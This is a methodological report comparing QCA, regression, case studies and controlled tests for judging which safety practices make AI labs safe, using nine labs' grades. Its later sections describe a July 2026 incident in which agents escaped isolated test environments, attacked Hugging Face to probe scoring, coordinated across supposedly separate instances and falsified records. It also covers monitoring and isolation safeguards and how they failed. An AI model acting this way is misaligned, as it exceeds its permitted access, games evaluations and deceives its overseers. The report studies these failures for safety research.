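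Incidents discovered late cause errors in the outcome coding. In July 2026, Anthropic's review of its test records uncovered a break-in from April. The break-in fell within the period the institute's evidence covers, but the reviewers could not have known about it. It might not have changed Anthropic's outcome code, since the company's B- is a full grade above the cut-off. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a C each, are closer to it.

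In some cases even the lab may not know its own record. The institute recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system.

Missing survey answers mainly affect how the practices are coded. Four of the nine labs did not answer the institute's survey, which covers matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblower protections and outside evaluations of models. If Alibaba Cloud has adequate risk assessment that outsiders cannot see, QCA would produce a second route to a good record, with risk assessment present and the other three practices absent.

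Hidden incidents also bias the outcome in one direction, by making an unsafe lab look safe. Five labs have good records at this cut-off, and the solution depends on three of them.

### What one wrong country does to a solution

Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis: How Inductive Use and Measurement Error Lead to Problematic Inference*, measured the effect of such errors on a dataset of 16 rich democracies. The outcome was a generous welfare state. The four conditions were a strong left party, strong unions, a corporatist industrial system (in which employers and unions bargain centrally) and a socially and culturally homogeneous population. The original solution had two routes to the outcome. Both required strong unions and corporatism, but one also required a strong left party and the other a homogeneous population.

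Hug first dropped countries from the data. Dropping Ireland eliminated the route through homogeneity, and dropping Belgium eliminated the route through left parties. Dropping any other single country made no difference. When Hug dropped each possible pair of countries in turn, the original solution stayed the same in 76% of trials.

These trials were part of Hug's argument that QCA is suitable for testing a theory that already specifies which combinations should matter and which cases it covers. Many researchers instead use QCA to produce the theory, and the result may then depend on whether the dataset includes Ireland. Researchers who study AI labs face the same problem, because no theory specifies which companies to include, and published lists of leading labs differ.

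Hug then left all 16 countries in and reversed the outcome of one country at a time. The solution survived in 12 of the 16 trials, or 75%. Hug writes that it survived in slightly under 40% of trials when two outcomes were reversed at a time, but the accompanying table lists the original solution in only 17.5%. The figures for one and two reversals also seem to use different consistency thresholds, since the 75% is correct for a threshold of 0.75 and the 17.5% for a threshold of 1.

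Thiem and colleagues later recounted the pairs at a threshold of 0.75 and found that 64 of the 120 change the solution, so 47% leave it intact. The table below compares the countries with the nine labs at the same thresholds:

| Data | Outcomes reversed | Solution survives, threshold 0.75 | Solution survives, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 countries | 1 | 75% | 44% |
| 16 countries | 2 | 47% | 18% |
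| Nine labs | 1 | 56% | 56% |
| Nine labs | 2 | 19% | 28% |

A lower threshold helps with the countries because five of them share one row. If one of the five is coded with the wrong outcome, consistency is 4/5, which still passes at 0.75. It doesn't help with the nine labs, because one error lowers the consistency of a row of three to 0.67. With two errors, the lower threshold can even produce a false finding. Two of the five labs that lack all four practices have good records. If two more were miscoded as having good records, the row's consistency would be 4/5, and the QCA result would be that having none of the practices is sufficient for a good record.

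Thiem and colleagues also found that Hug had accidentally miscoded the outcome for Germany and the Netherlands. The errors do not change the main solution, but they show how easily miscoding happens, even when a researcher is writing about miscoding and has only 16 cases to code.

Hug cites a survey in which about 10% of respondents misreported whether they had changed jobs, and estimates of up to 20% misclassification in data on civil war and protest. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI labs. If each lab's outcome had a 10% chance of being miscoded, the chance that at least one of nine outcomes was wrong would be 61%.

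### Can artificial data test QCA?

Hug altered real data, so nobody could tell whether the original solution was true. With artificial data, a researcher decides what causes the outcome and can check whether QCA finds it. Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) tested QCA this way in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* and condemned it as a way to identify "asymmetric causal illusions".

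Their first simulation contained an error, which Rohlfing called a "notorious mistake", so the case against QCA should not rest on that simulation. In one of the replies, *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions*, Olsen (2014) ran some of the reported results through the standard software and got the same answers. Olsen saw the dispute as being about what those answers mean.

Olsen objected that artificial data come with no background knowledge for a researcher to use. In a real study, if an unexpected condition seemed to matter, the researcher would investigate what it does and revise the theory, but invented numbers leave nothing to investigate. Olsen also argued that Lucas and Szatrowski had generated their data with a random error term, instead of building in the mixture of necessary, sufficient and INUS conditions that QCA looks for.

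Rohlfing (2015) points out in *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis* that the objection about background knowledge would make QCA itself unnecessary. Researchers who know their cases so well that they can always tell which conditions are irrelevant have already done what the truth table is meant to do. If they do need QCA, their knowledge must be incomplete, and it is reasonable to ask how the algorithm performs when they have made a mistake. Rohlfing adds that anyone who reruns an analysis with a different threshold is already running a simulation.

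But Rohlfing also faults Lucas and Szatrowski for relying on single artificial datasets, which might or might not happen to suit QCA. Researchers need to repeat the test on many datasets to learn how a method performs in general.

Simulations show how an unnoticed error affects the results, but the number of errors that go unnoticed depends on how well the researcher knows the cases. A historian with access to archives may catch most of them. An outsider who studies AI labs through company documents will catch fewer, so the simulations are more relevant to labs than to many of the subjects social scientists study with QCA.

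*Surprised, anyone?* (2015), a post on Rohlfing's blog, argues that critics had shown only what everyone should expect. Measurement error threatens every method, and when researchers learned that leaving out a variable could bias regression, they worked out the consequences and found remedies rather than abandoning the method. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects QCA merely because it is sensitive to errors, but how much those errors change the result still matters to someone who has to act on it.

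### An incomplete answer can be correct

Baumgartner and Thiem accepted that testing QCA requires artificial data, but argued that the earlier simulations had applied the wrong standard. QCA failed those tests whenever it did not return the complete causal structure, but a method working from limited data can miss part of that structure without reporting anything false.

The invented example has two routes to safety, testing with a power to halt (T·P) and narrow release with containment (N·C). If no lab in the data uses the second route, QCA may return only T·P → safe. That answer is incomplete, but both conditions in it do contribute to safety. If QCA returned T·P·M → safe, it would wrongly imply that monitoring (M) also contributes. Baumgartner and Thiem would count only the second answer as an error.

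In their own tests, they generated data from known causal structures and checked whether QCA's results were true of those structures. The parsimonious solution passed but the conservative and intermediate solutions failed, which fits Baumgartner's position in the dispute over solution types. They advised researchers to stop inferring causes from the two that failed.

Bad safety advice can meet this standard. In the example, "Testing → safe" would also count as correct because testing is part of a cause of safety, even though testing alone is not enough.

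### The double bind

Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, adopted their standard and still found serious problems. The simulations used Baumgartner and Thiem's invented causal law, which has four conditions and one outcome. Arel-Bundock generated hundreds of thousands of datasets with 20 to 300 cases and put into each up to three cases that contradict the law, as a miscoded case might.

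Arel-Bundock scored the results on wrongness, the share of the causal claims in a QCA solution that are false, and completeness, the share of the true claims that the solution contains. When QCA returned several rival solutions, Arel-Bundock scored only the best one. This favored QCA, because a researcher with real data cannot tell which rival is best. On the nine-lab table, for example, QCA would pass if any of the three parsimonious solutions were right.

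With 49 sound cases and one bad one, about 30% of the claims were false. Three bad cases raised this to about 60%. Adding sound cases did not help when the consistency threshold was 1, the default in several QCA programs, because a single contrary case then disqualifies a row, no matter how many sound cases the row contains. With 300 cases, about 38% of the claims were false with one bad case and more than 70% with three.

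Lowering the threshold to 0.75 helped considerably in large datasets, where one bad case is a small part of a row with many cases, but it helped less in small ones. One bad case still made about 20% of the claims false in datasets of 50, and about 30% when there were only 20 sound cases. This is because a row needs at least four cases to stay at or above 0.75 if one is wrong, and at least eight if two are. In the nine-lab table, no row that supports a solution has more than three cases.

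Finding the whole causal law also takes more cases. Even when every valid combination was equally common, QCA was unlikely to recover the whole law with fewer than about 70 cases. When some combinations were more common than others, as they usually are in real data, having more than 300 cases did not guarantee recovery of the whole law.

A small dataset leaves too many combinations unobserved, while a large one is harder to keep free of errors. Arel-Bundock calls this a double bind. If each case has a 2% chance of being miscoded, the chance of at least one error is 17% with nine cases, 64% with 50 and almost 100% with 300. Researchers cannot easily settle on a safe size in between. Half of the 199 QCA articles that Arel-Bundock collected covered fewer than 63 cases, and a quarter covered fewer than 25.

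The small-sample problem is at its worst with nine labs, which is less than half the smallest sample in the simulations. The labs also fill only three of the 16 rows. Researchers should be better placed to avoid errors, because they can study nine companies far more closely than 300, but this depends on access to the companies' records. Arel-Bundock likewise concludes that qualitative work has a crucial role in guarding against errors.

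Having only nine labs, too few for regression, is not by itself a good enough reason to choose QCA, either. The first error listed in *Common Errors in QCA* (2024), a guide for users of the method, is using QCA as a substitute for small-sample statistics.

### What robustness checks can repair

The simplest check is to recode a doubtful case and run the analysis again. Stokke did this in the study of fishing agreements. Hug considers this better than the usual practice but not a rigorous test, because it covers only errors the researcher already suspects.

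Thiem and colleagues developed a more systematic check that calculates how likely a solution is to survive errors in the outcome. If each case has the same independent chance p of a wrong outcome, the researcher can calculate the probability that each row keeps its classification and multiply these probabilities together. For the nine labs at a threshold of 0.75, this gives

chance of survival = (1 − p)^3 × (1 − p) × r

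The first term is the chance that the outcomes of all three leading labs are coded correctly, and the second is the chance that Meta's is. The last term, r, is the chance that the row of five labs stays below the threshold, and it is close to 1 when errors are rare. The solution would survive 81% of the time if p is 5%, 64% if p is 10% and 38% if p is 20%.

Thiem and colleagues prefer to treat errors as independent, rather than fix their number as Hug does, because a researcher who learns that one country is miscoded normally learns nothing about the others. Labs may be an exception, because the same panel graded all nine from the same evidence. If the institute overlooked a type of harm, several grades could be wrong together. The formula also treats good and bad records as equally likely to be wrong, although hidden incidents can make only the good ones wrong. It also covers only errors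 in the outcome, while 18 of the 22 entries that can change the nine-lab solution record practices.

Ioana-Elena Oana and Carsten Schneider's robustness protocol mainly tests how the solution depends on the researcher's own settings. The researcher finds how far each cut-off or threshold can move before the solution changes, then compares the original solution with those from other plausible settings. The part these solutions share is the robust core. The protocol also identifies the cases that move in or out of the solution as the settings change.

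On the nine-lab table, the three leading labs belong to the solution at D+, C- and C, while Meta belongs to it only at D+, so the result looks fairly robust. But as Rohlfing points out, a solution can hold at every setting and still be false. If Google DeepMind has had a serious incident that nobody knows about, the same mistake is present at every setting, and comparing the solutions cannot reveal it.

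Testing a result only by dropping cases can also give readers far too much confidence. The conservative nine-lab solution stays the same if a researcher removes any one or two labs, but it disappears if a single leading lab's outcome is miscoded.

Hug recommends Braumoeller and Goertz's test of whether exceptions to a claim are more common than measurement error would produce. They designed it for necessary conditions, but it works for sufficient ones too. Suppose Google DeepMind really has a bad record, so one of the three labs with all four practices is an exception. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate of exceptions is then only 1.7%. If about one outcome in nine (11%) is miscoded, the error rate is above that bound, so a researcher using the test would attribute the exception to error and keep the claim that the four practices are sufficient.

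The test is useful when a researcher has many cases and can estimate the error rate well. With three labs, it would let the researcher dismiss a real failure as a coding mistake. Hug also cites a rule from the same work that a claim of necessity needs at least seven supporting cases. An equivalent rule for sufficiency would exclude the nine-lab result.

With so few labs, a researcher can take the more direct approach of changing each entry in turn, listing those that alter the solution, and investigating them first. In the nine-lab table, 22 entries alter the solution. Fifteen of them concern Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all answered the institute's survey. One is Meta's record on current harms. The other six cover risk assessment, governance and information sharing at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. To check those six, a researcher would have to find evidence that the companies have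 not published.

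## The same question by regression and by case study

Researchers who don't use QCA would probably run a regression on the nine labs or do case studies of one or two. They would have the same evidence, so comparing these methods with QCA helps separate the problems of QCA from the problem of having only nine labs.

### A regression with nine labs

At a cut-off of C-, a researcher can code each practice and a good record as 1 or 0, then use linear regression to estimate how much each practice adds to the probability of a good record. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, risk assessment (R), governance (G) and information sharing (I) are all adequate at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and inadequate everywhere else, so the three columns are identical. With S for safety frameworks, the best-fitting equation is

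probability of a good record = 0.4 − 0.4·S + r·R + g·G + i·I, where r + g + i = 1

Any three numbers that add up to 1 fit equally well. Risk assessment could account for the whole effect, each practice could account for a third of it, or risk assessment could add 5 while the other two subtract 2 each. The −0.4 for safety frameworks comes entirely from Meta, the only lab with an adequate framework and none of the other practices.

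Most statistical software drops two of the three identical columns and marks them as omitted. The identical columns also cause QCA to produce three rival minimal solutions, but a researcher who looks only at the conservative solution gets no warning that the columns are identical.

At a cut-off of C, the problem is different. Risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing now match the good records exactly. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, models the probability of a good record as

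1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·X))

where X is 1 if a lab has the practice. The software looks for the values of a and b that make the observed records most likely. If a is −b/2, the nine records have a probability of 6% with b at 2, 94% with b at 10 and 99.96% with b at 20. A larger b always fits better, so there is no best estimate. Statisticians call this perfect separation. The estimate for risk assessment also grows without limit at C-, because every lab that has the practice has a good record.

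Without an adjustment, the estimated odds ratio at C would be infinite. A common fix is to add half a lab to each of the four groups formed by whether a lab has the practice and whether its record is good. The odds of a good record at C are then 91 times as high with the practice, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to more than 5,000.

Regression can also use the grades themselves, which avoids the cut-offs. The grades for any two of the four practices have a correlation between 0.90 and 0.95, so the software can separate them, but only just:

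| Practice | Change in current-harms grade for each extra grade point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | −1.5 | −3.3 to 0.3 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.6 | −1.4 to 2.6 |
| Governance | 0.0 | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| Information sharing | 1.7 | −0.3 to 3.8 |

Taken literally, the negative estimate for risk assessment means that better risk assessment makes a lab's record worse. The estimate is negative mainly because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have an F for risk assessment and a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI have better grades for risk assessment and worse ones for current harms. This failure is easier to miss because the equation accounts for 86% of the variation in the current-harms grades. However, the intervals all include zero, which is a warning sign.

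### Average effects and set relations

More labs would help both methods, but the methods would still estimate different things. In this report's first example, twelve invented labs were safe only if they had both external testing (T) and a body with the power to halt a release (P). In a regression on those two practices, testing raises the probability of safety by 0.41 and the power to halt a release raises it by 0.53.

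The figure for testing is close to its true average effect. Testing keeps a lab safe if the lab also has a power to halt, and otherwise has no effect. Five of the twelve labs have that power, so the average effect is 5/12, or 0.42. This average depends on the mix of labs, and would be 1 if all twelve had a power to halt and 0 if none did. The QCA result, T·P → safe, identifies the labs in which testing works, but does not give the average benefit of requiring it.

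Baumgartner and Ambuehl describe the two families of methods as complements for this reason. Researchers use regression to examine whether more of one thing goes with more of another, and by how much, while they use QCA and coincidence analysis to examine whether one thing implies another.

Critics reply that QCA is less distinctive than its users believe. Seawright argues that QCA, like linear regression, assumes a particular shape for every relationship. Regression normally assumes a straight line, while QCA assumes a threshold at which a condition starts to work. If a moderate amount of secrecy were safest for labs, researchers using either method would miss this unless they had thought of it in advance and coded "moderate secrecy" separately. Both methods also require assumptions about combinations that no case displays. QCA users choose an assumption for each such combination, while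 regression users extend the line, and Seawright sees no general advantage in either approach.

*Set-Theoretic Comparative Methods* (Collier 2014) introduces a symposium of critics who share many of QCA's aims but doubt its tools. One contributor, Sean Tanner, compared five policy evaluations that used QCA with six that used standard methods. Tanner points out that government programmes often have small effects that policymakers still want to know about. One of the standard studies used an admissions lottery to estimate how much charter schools improved reading scores, and found a modest gain. The QCA studies tended to return long lists of causal paths, some covering one or two cases. Policymakers could not learn from these lists how much a programme helped.

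Tanner's complaint matters for AI regulation because a rule that cut the risk of a serious incident by a fifth could be well worth having and still fail any test of sufficiency. But the lottery worked because it assigned many pupils to schools at random. Nobody assigns safety practices to AI labs at random, and nine labs would be too few to detect a small effect even if somebody did.

The political scientist Jack Paine took the criticism further, arguing that set-theoretic methods fit within the existing statistical framework and that researchers should abandon these methods. Thiem, Baumgartner and Damien Bol take the opposite view in *Still Lost in Translation*. They deny that the two families of methods share a logic of inference, that both can test the same hypotheses, or that a combination in QCA is the same as an interaction in regression.

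### Interaction terms and Boolean logit

When the effect of one practice depends on another, a regression can include their product, called an interaction term. For the twelve invented labs, adding the product of T and P gives

probability of safety = 0 + 0·T + 0·P + 1·T·P

Now neither testing nor a power to halt has an effect alone, but together they have a full effect, as QCA found. Results like this support critics who see QCA as regression in another form.

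But an interaction can also appear when practices don't need each other. Suppose testing alone keeps a lab safe, and so does narrow release (N). The equation is then

probability of safety = T + N − T·N

The last term only stops a lab with both practices from having a probability of 2. A researcher who ignored Thiem's third distinction could misread the term as evidence of a combination, whereas QCA would correctly return two separate routes, T + N.

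Adding interaction terms to a regression doesn't make up for the shortage of labs. A regression that allows every interaction among four practices has 16 coefficients, one for each row of the truth table. At a cut-off of C-, the nine labs fall into three rows, which is enough to estimate only three of the coefficients. The researcher has to assume values for the rest, usually zero.

Braumoeller's Boolean logit is another middle position. The researcher first writes down the logical structure, such as "testing *and* a power to halt". The model then gives each part its own probability and combines them:

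- For AND, it multiplies the probabilities. If testing does its job 90% of the time and the halting body does so 80% of the time, the combination works 72% of the time.
- For OR, it multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1. If a lab also has narrow release, which works half the time, the probability of safety is 1 − 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.86.

The probabilities can depend on evidence, such as how many weeks the testers had. Boolean logit keeps QCA's combinations and alternative routes, but it allows a sound combination to fail sometimes.

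In Collier's symposium, Braumoeller places methods on a scale from those that rely most on assumptions to those that need the most information. QCA is at the first end, Boolean logit is at the other, and interaction terms are in between. The nine-lab table has too little information even for interaction terms, and its identical columns and perfect separation would make Boolean logit fail too.

Logic regression is even closer to QCA, because it searches for the and/or combinations that best predict an outcome, so the researcher doesn't have to specify them. Baumgartner and Falk compared it with coincidence analysis and found that the two have complementary strengths and weaknesses, so researchers could use each to check the other. But if two practices appear in exactly the same labs, their columns in the data are identical, and both methods can agree on one answer even though others fit the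 data equally well.

### Comparing two or three labs

Case studies are the older way to work with few companies. In 1843, the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the usual rules for comparing cases. Under the method of agreement, a researcher takes cases with the same outcome and looks for the one condition they share. Under the method of difference, the researcher takes two cases that are alike in all but one condition and checks whether their outcomes differ.

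Neither rule suits the nine labs. At a cut-off of C-, no practice is shared by all five labs with good records, so the method of agreement would eliminate all four practices, although some may have helped the three leading labs. The method of difference compares labs that differ in exactly one practice. At the same cut-off, the only such comparisons are between Meta, whose only adequate practice is its safety framework, and each of the five labs with none of the four. Comparing Meta with Z.ai suggests that a framework makes a lab's record worse, while comparing Meta with xAI suggests that it makes no difference. At a cut-off of C, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ only in governance and both have good records, so governance appears to make no difference.

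Stanley Lieberson, who also proposed testing QCA on shuffled data, objected in 1991 that such comparisons work with few cases only if causes operate without exception, the outcome has a single cause, causes don't interact, and the data contain no errors.

Suppose testing halves a lab's annual risk of a serious incident, from 40% to 20%. A researcher compares one lab that tests with one that doesn't, and they are otherwise identical:

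| What happens to the pair | Probability | Conclusion by the method of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lab that tests is safe | 32% | Testing prevents incidents |
| Only the lab that doesn't test is safe | 12% | Testing causes incidents |
| Both are safe, or neither is | 56% | Testing makes no difference |

In about two comparisons out of three, the researcher would miss a practice that halves the risk. QCA was designed to handle several causes and their interactions, so it avoids part of Lieberson's objection, but chance and coding errors can still distort its results.

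Real labs also differ in more than the practice being studied. Seawright shows in *Beyond Mill* that a paired comparison gives the right answer only if the case without the practice had exactly the outcome the other case would have had without it. Regression makes a weaker assumption, because unrelated differences between cases can average out in a large study, but not when each side of the comparison is a single lab.

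Seawright illustrates this with two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard. Koch has been more open about politics, perhaps because Menard owns a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the two also differ in family background, home city and philanthropy, and a reader who thinks any of these differences affected their openness has no reason to accept the boycott explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in at least as many ways.

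Seawright still recommends comparing cases for other purposes, such as refining definitions and developing ideas about when a cause has an effect. For example, comparing how the bodies with "power to halt" operate at two labs could show that the term covers two quite different arrangements.

### Looking for evidence inside a case

Process tracing doesn't need a matching lab. The researcher studies the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome in one case, and asks what evidence there should be if each explanation were true.

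Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests are especially useful. A hoop test looks for evidence that would almost certainly exist if the explanation were true. Missing evidence counts strongly against the explanation, but finding it adds little support. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but failing to find it does little to weaken the explanation.

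Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that outside testing kept a lab safe last year. A hoop test would check whether the testers had access before release. A smoking-gun test would look for a dated record showing that they reported a dangerous flaw and that the lab delayed the release to fix it. With invented probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
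|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 98% | 70% | 58% | 6% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

Because labs keep such records private, the researcher has only a 30% chance of finding the smoking gun even if testing worked. Finding nothing therefore lowers their belief that testing worked only from 50% to 41%.

### What the July break-in can show

OpenAI gave three outside researchers unusual access after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days at the company. They examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including the agents' written reasoning, and tens of thousands of messages between agents that should have been isolated.

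The investigators' findings about motive are a good example of process tracing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal test solutions. If that were the whole explanation, agents that already had the solutions would have had no reason to continue. But many of them did continue, because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

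The effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope that OpenAI had agreed with the investigators. The evidence on that comes from the company itself, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Safeguard | Status during the incident | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | In place, and the models got around it | This isolation was not sufficient to contain these models |
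| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Used on much of the company's other work, but not on these tests | The incident was not a test of monitoring |
| Instructions and automatic checks used in public products | Not applied | The incident was not a test of these either |
| Response to early warnings | A team saw related behaviour in late May, but leaders handling a security incident in early July did not know its significance | Noticing a problem was not sufficient for a timely response |

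A table with one row per lab would lose these distinctions. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, so a researcher could reasonably code it as having monitoring. The July incident would then count as a failure of monitoring, even though nobody had switched it on for the tests involved. A better condition would be "monitors every internal test of its most capable models".

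One failure can show that the safeguards in place were insufficient, but not that adding the missing ones would have been enough. OpenAI tried to find out by running its monitors on the old records, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence that monitoring can detect such behaviour, but the company had improved its monitoring methods with this incident in mind. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the warning signs in May had not led to an adequate response.

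The incident does not show that monitoring is necessary, either. Stronger isolation might have contained the models without it.

Within-case evidence has its own errors. About 7% of the agents' records contained deliberately falsified entries. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records, and a few of the attacking agents were copies of that model. They found no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

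### QCA first, then case studies

QCA and process tracing can work together. QCA finds a pattern across cases and sorts them by how well they fit it, and the researcher then traces the process in a few of them. Ingo Rohlfing and Carsten Schneider have developed rules for choosing which. Applied to the conservative solution at a cut-off of C-, with all four practices sufficient for a good record, the rules sort the labs like this:

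| Type of case | Labs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Typical: has the combination and the outcome | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Whether each practice changed a decision that prevented harm |
| Deviant for consistency: has the combination but not the outcome | None (Meta, at a cut-off of D+) | A missing condition that would explain the failure |
| Deviant for coverage: has the outcome but not the combination | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Another route to a good record |
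| Neither | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | Little alone, but useful for comparison |

A researcher can use typical cases to choose between the rival solutions. If the files at all three leading labs showed that risk assessments had stopped dangerous releases, while nothing connected governance or information sharing to any decision, the researcher would have a reason to prefer the first solution. The scores in the table can't provide such a reason.

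To explain a case that is deviant for coverage, the researcher compares it with a case from the same row that has the opposite outcome. Z.ai and DeepSeek are a natural pair because both are Chinese and neither has any of the four practices at this cut-off, but only Z.ai has a good record. The difference comes from something missing from the table, unless the grades are wrong or Z.ai was lucky.

The design needs similar access to labs that succeeded and labs that failed. Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, as they did at OpenAI. Few companies would open their files so that outsiders could study why they had avoided failure. Without those files, a researcher may learn a lot about how safeguards fail but very little about whether they caused the successes.

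### Changes within a lab and controlled tests

Comparing a lab with itself over time removes many of the differences that distort comparisons between labs. After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. A researcher could compare serious incidents at OpenAI before and after the change.

OpenAI also strengthened its isolation, restricted internet access, expanded its alignment training and rewrote its rules for escalating alerts. If incidents fall, the reason could be any of these changes, or luck. A lab that averages two serious incidents a year would have about a 14% chance of a year without any. Better monitoring may also raise the number of known incidents. Introducing monitoring on some projects a few months before others would give a fairer comparison.

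A controlled test can better isolate a safeguard's effect. OpenAI built one that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on the July tasks. In some comparisons, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software environment of the public ChatGPT product. This is much stronger evidence of an effect than anything in the nine-lab table, because the researchers chose which runs had the safeguards.

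But the test changed the instructions and the software environment together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. This is the problem of identical columns again, but here it is easy to solve. Four sets of runs, with both safeguards, each one alone, and neither, would separate their effects. With four technical safeguards, 16 sets of runs would fill every row of the truth table, including the combinations that no lab has used.

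Controlled tests can examine sufficiency directly. If about 3,000 independent runs with a combination of safeguards produced no failures, the 95% lower bound on its consistency would be 0.999. But runs are not always independent. In July, around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found a way to help each other. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. And researchers cannot assign a company a new board or a different attitude to whistleblowers, so these tests can show whether technical safeguards are sufficient, but governance has to be studied with the weaker designs.

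| Design | Cases needed | Claim it can support | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Dozens of labs or more, with practices that vary separately | The average effect of a practice | Practices that come in bundles cannot be separated |
| Boolean logit | More than an ordinary regression | How reliably a combination named in advance works | Too little data for any estimate |
| QCA | At least 12 to 15 labs | Which combinations consistently occurred with good records | Empty rows, chance patterns and single coding errors |
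| Paired comparison | Two labs | A possible cause to investigate | The labs differ in other ways, or one was lucky |
| Process tracing | One lab, with access to its records | How a particular outcome came about | Missing or false records, and doubtful relevance to other labs |
| QCA followed by process tracing | At least 12 to 15 labs, with access to several | A pattern across labs, with evidence of how it arose | Labs with good records have little reason to open their files |
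| Before-and-after comparison | One lab, observed over several periods | Whether safety changed when a practice did | Other changes at the same time |
| Controlled test | Hundreds or thousands of runs of a model | The effect of technical safeguards, alone or combined | Real use differs from the test |
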